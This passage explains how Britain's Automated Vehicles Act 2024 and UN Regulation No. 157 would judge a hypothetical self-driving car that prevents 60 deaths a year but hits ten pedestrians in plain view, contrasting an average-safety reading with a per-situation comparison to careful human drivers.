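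Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make Britain's roads safer overall. Reducing the number of deaths is therefore not enough by itself. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to write the principles, and it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

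Whether the imagined car would qualify in Britain depends on how the principles apply the comparison with careful drivers. If the comparison is based on average safety, the car's successes elsewhere could offset the ten pedestrians, but if it applies to each kind of situation, the car fails. The law on human drivers supports the stricter reading, because a person commits careless driving by falling below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and years of good driving beforehand are no defence. But the Act refers to a level of safety, which could mean an average.

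The United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, are more specific. Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires them to be free of unreasonable risk and to cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Where it sets no exact test for a sudden hazard, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. In early 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum was preparing a regulation for automated driving systems in general, with a vote planned for June.

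Regulation No. 157 leaves little room for offsetting a system's failures against the deaths it prevents. Among other things, a system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car in plain view. The imagined car would break that rule ten times a year, and the 60 deaths it prevented would not count in its favour.
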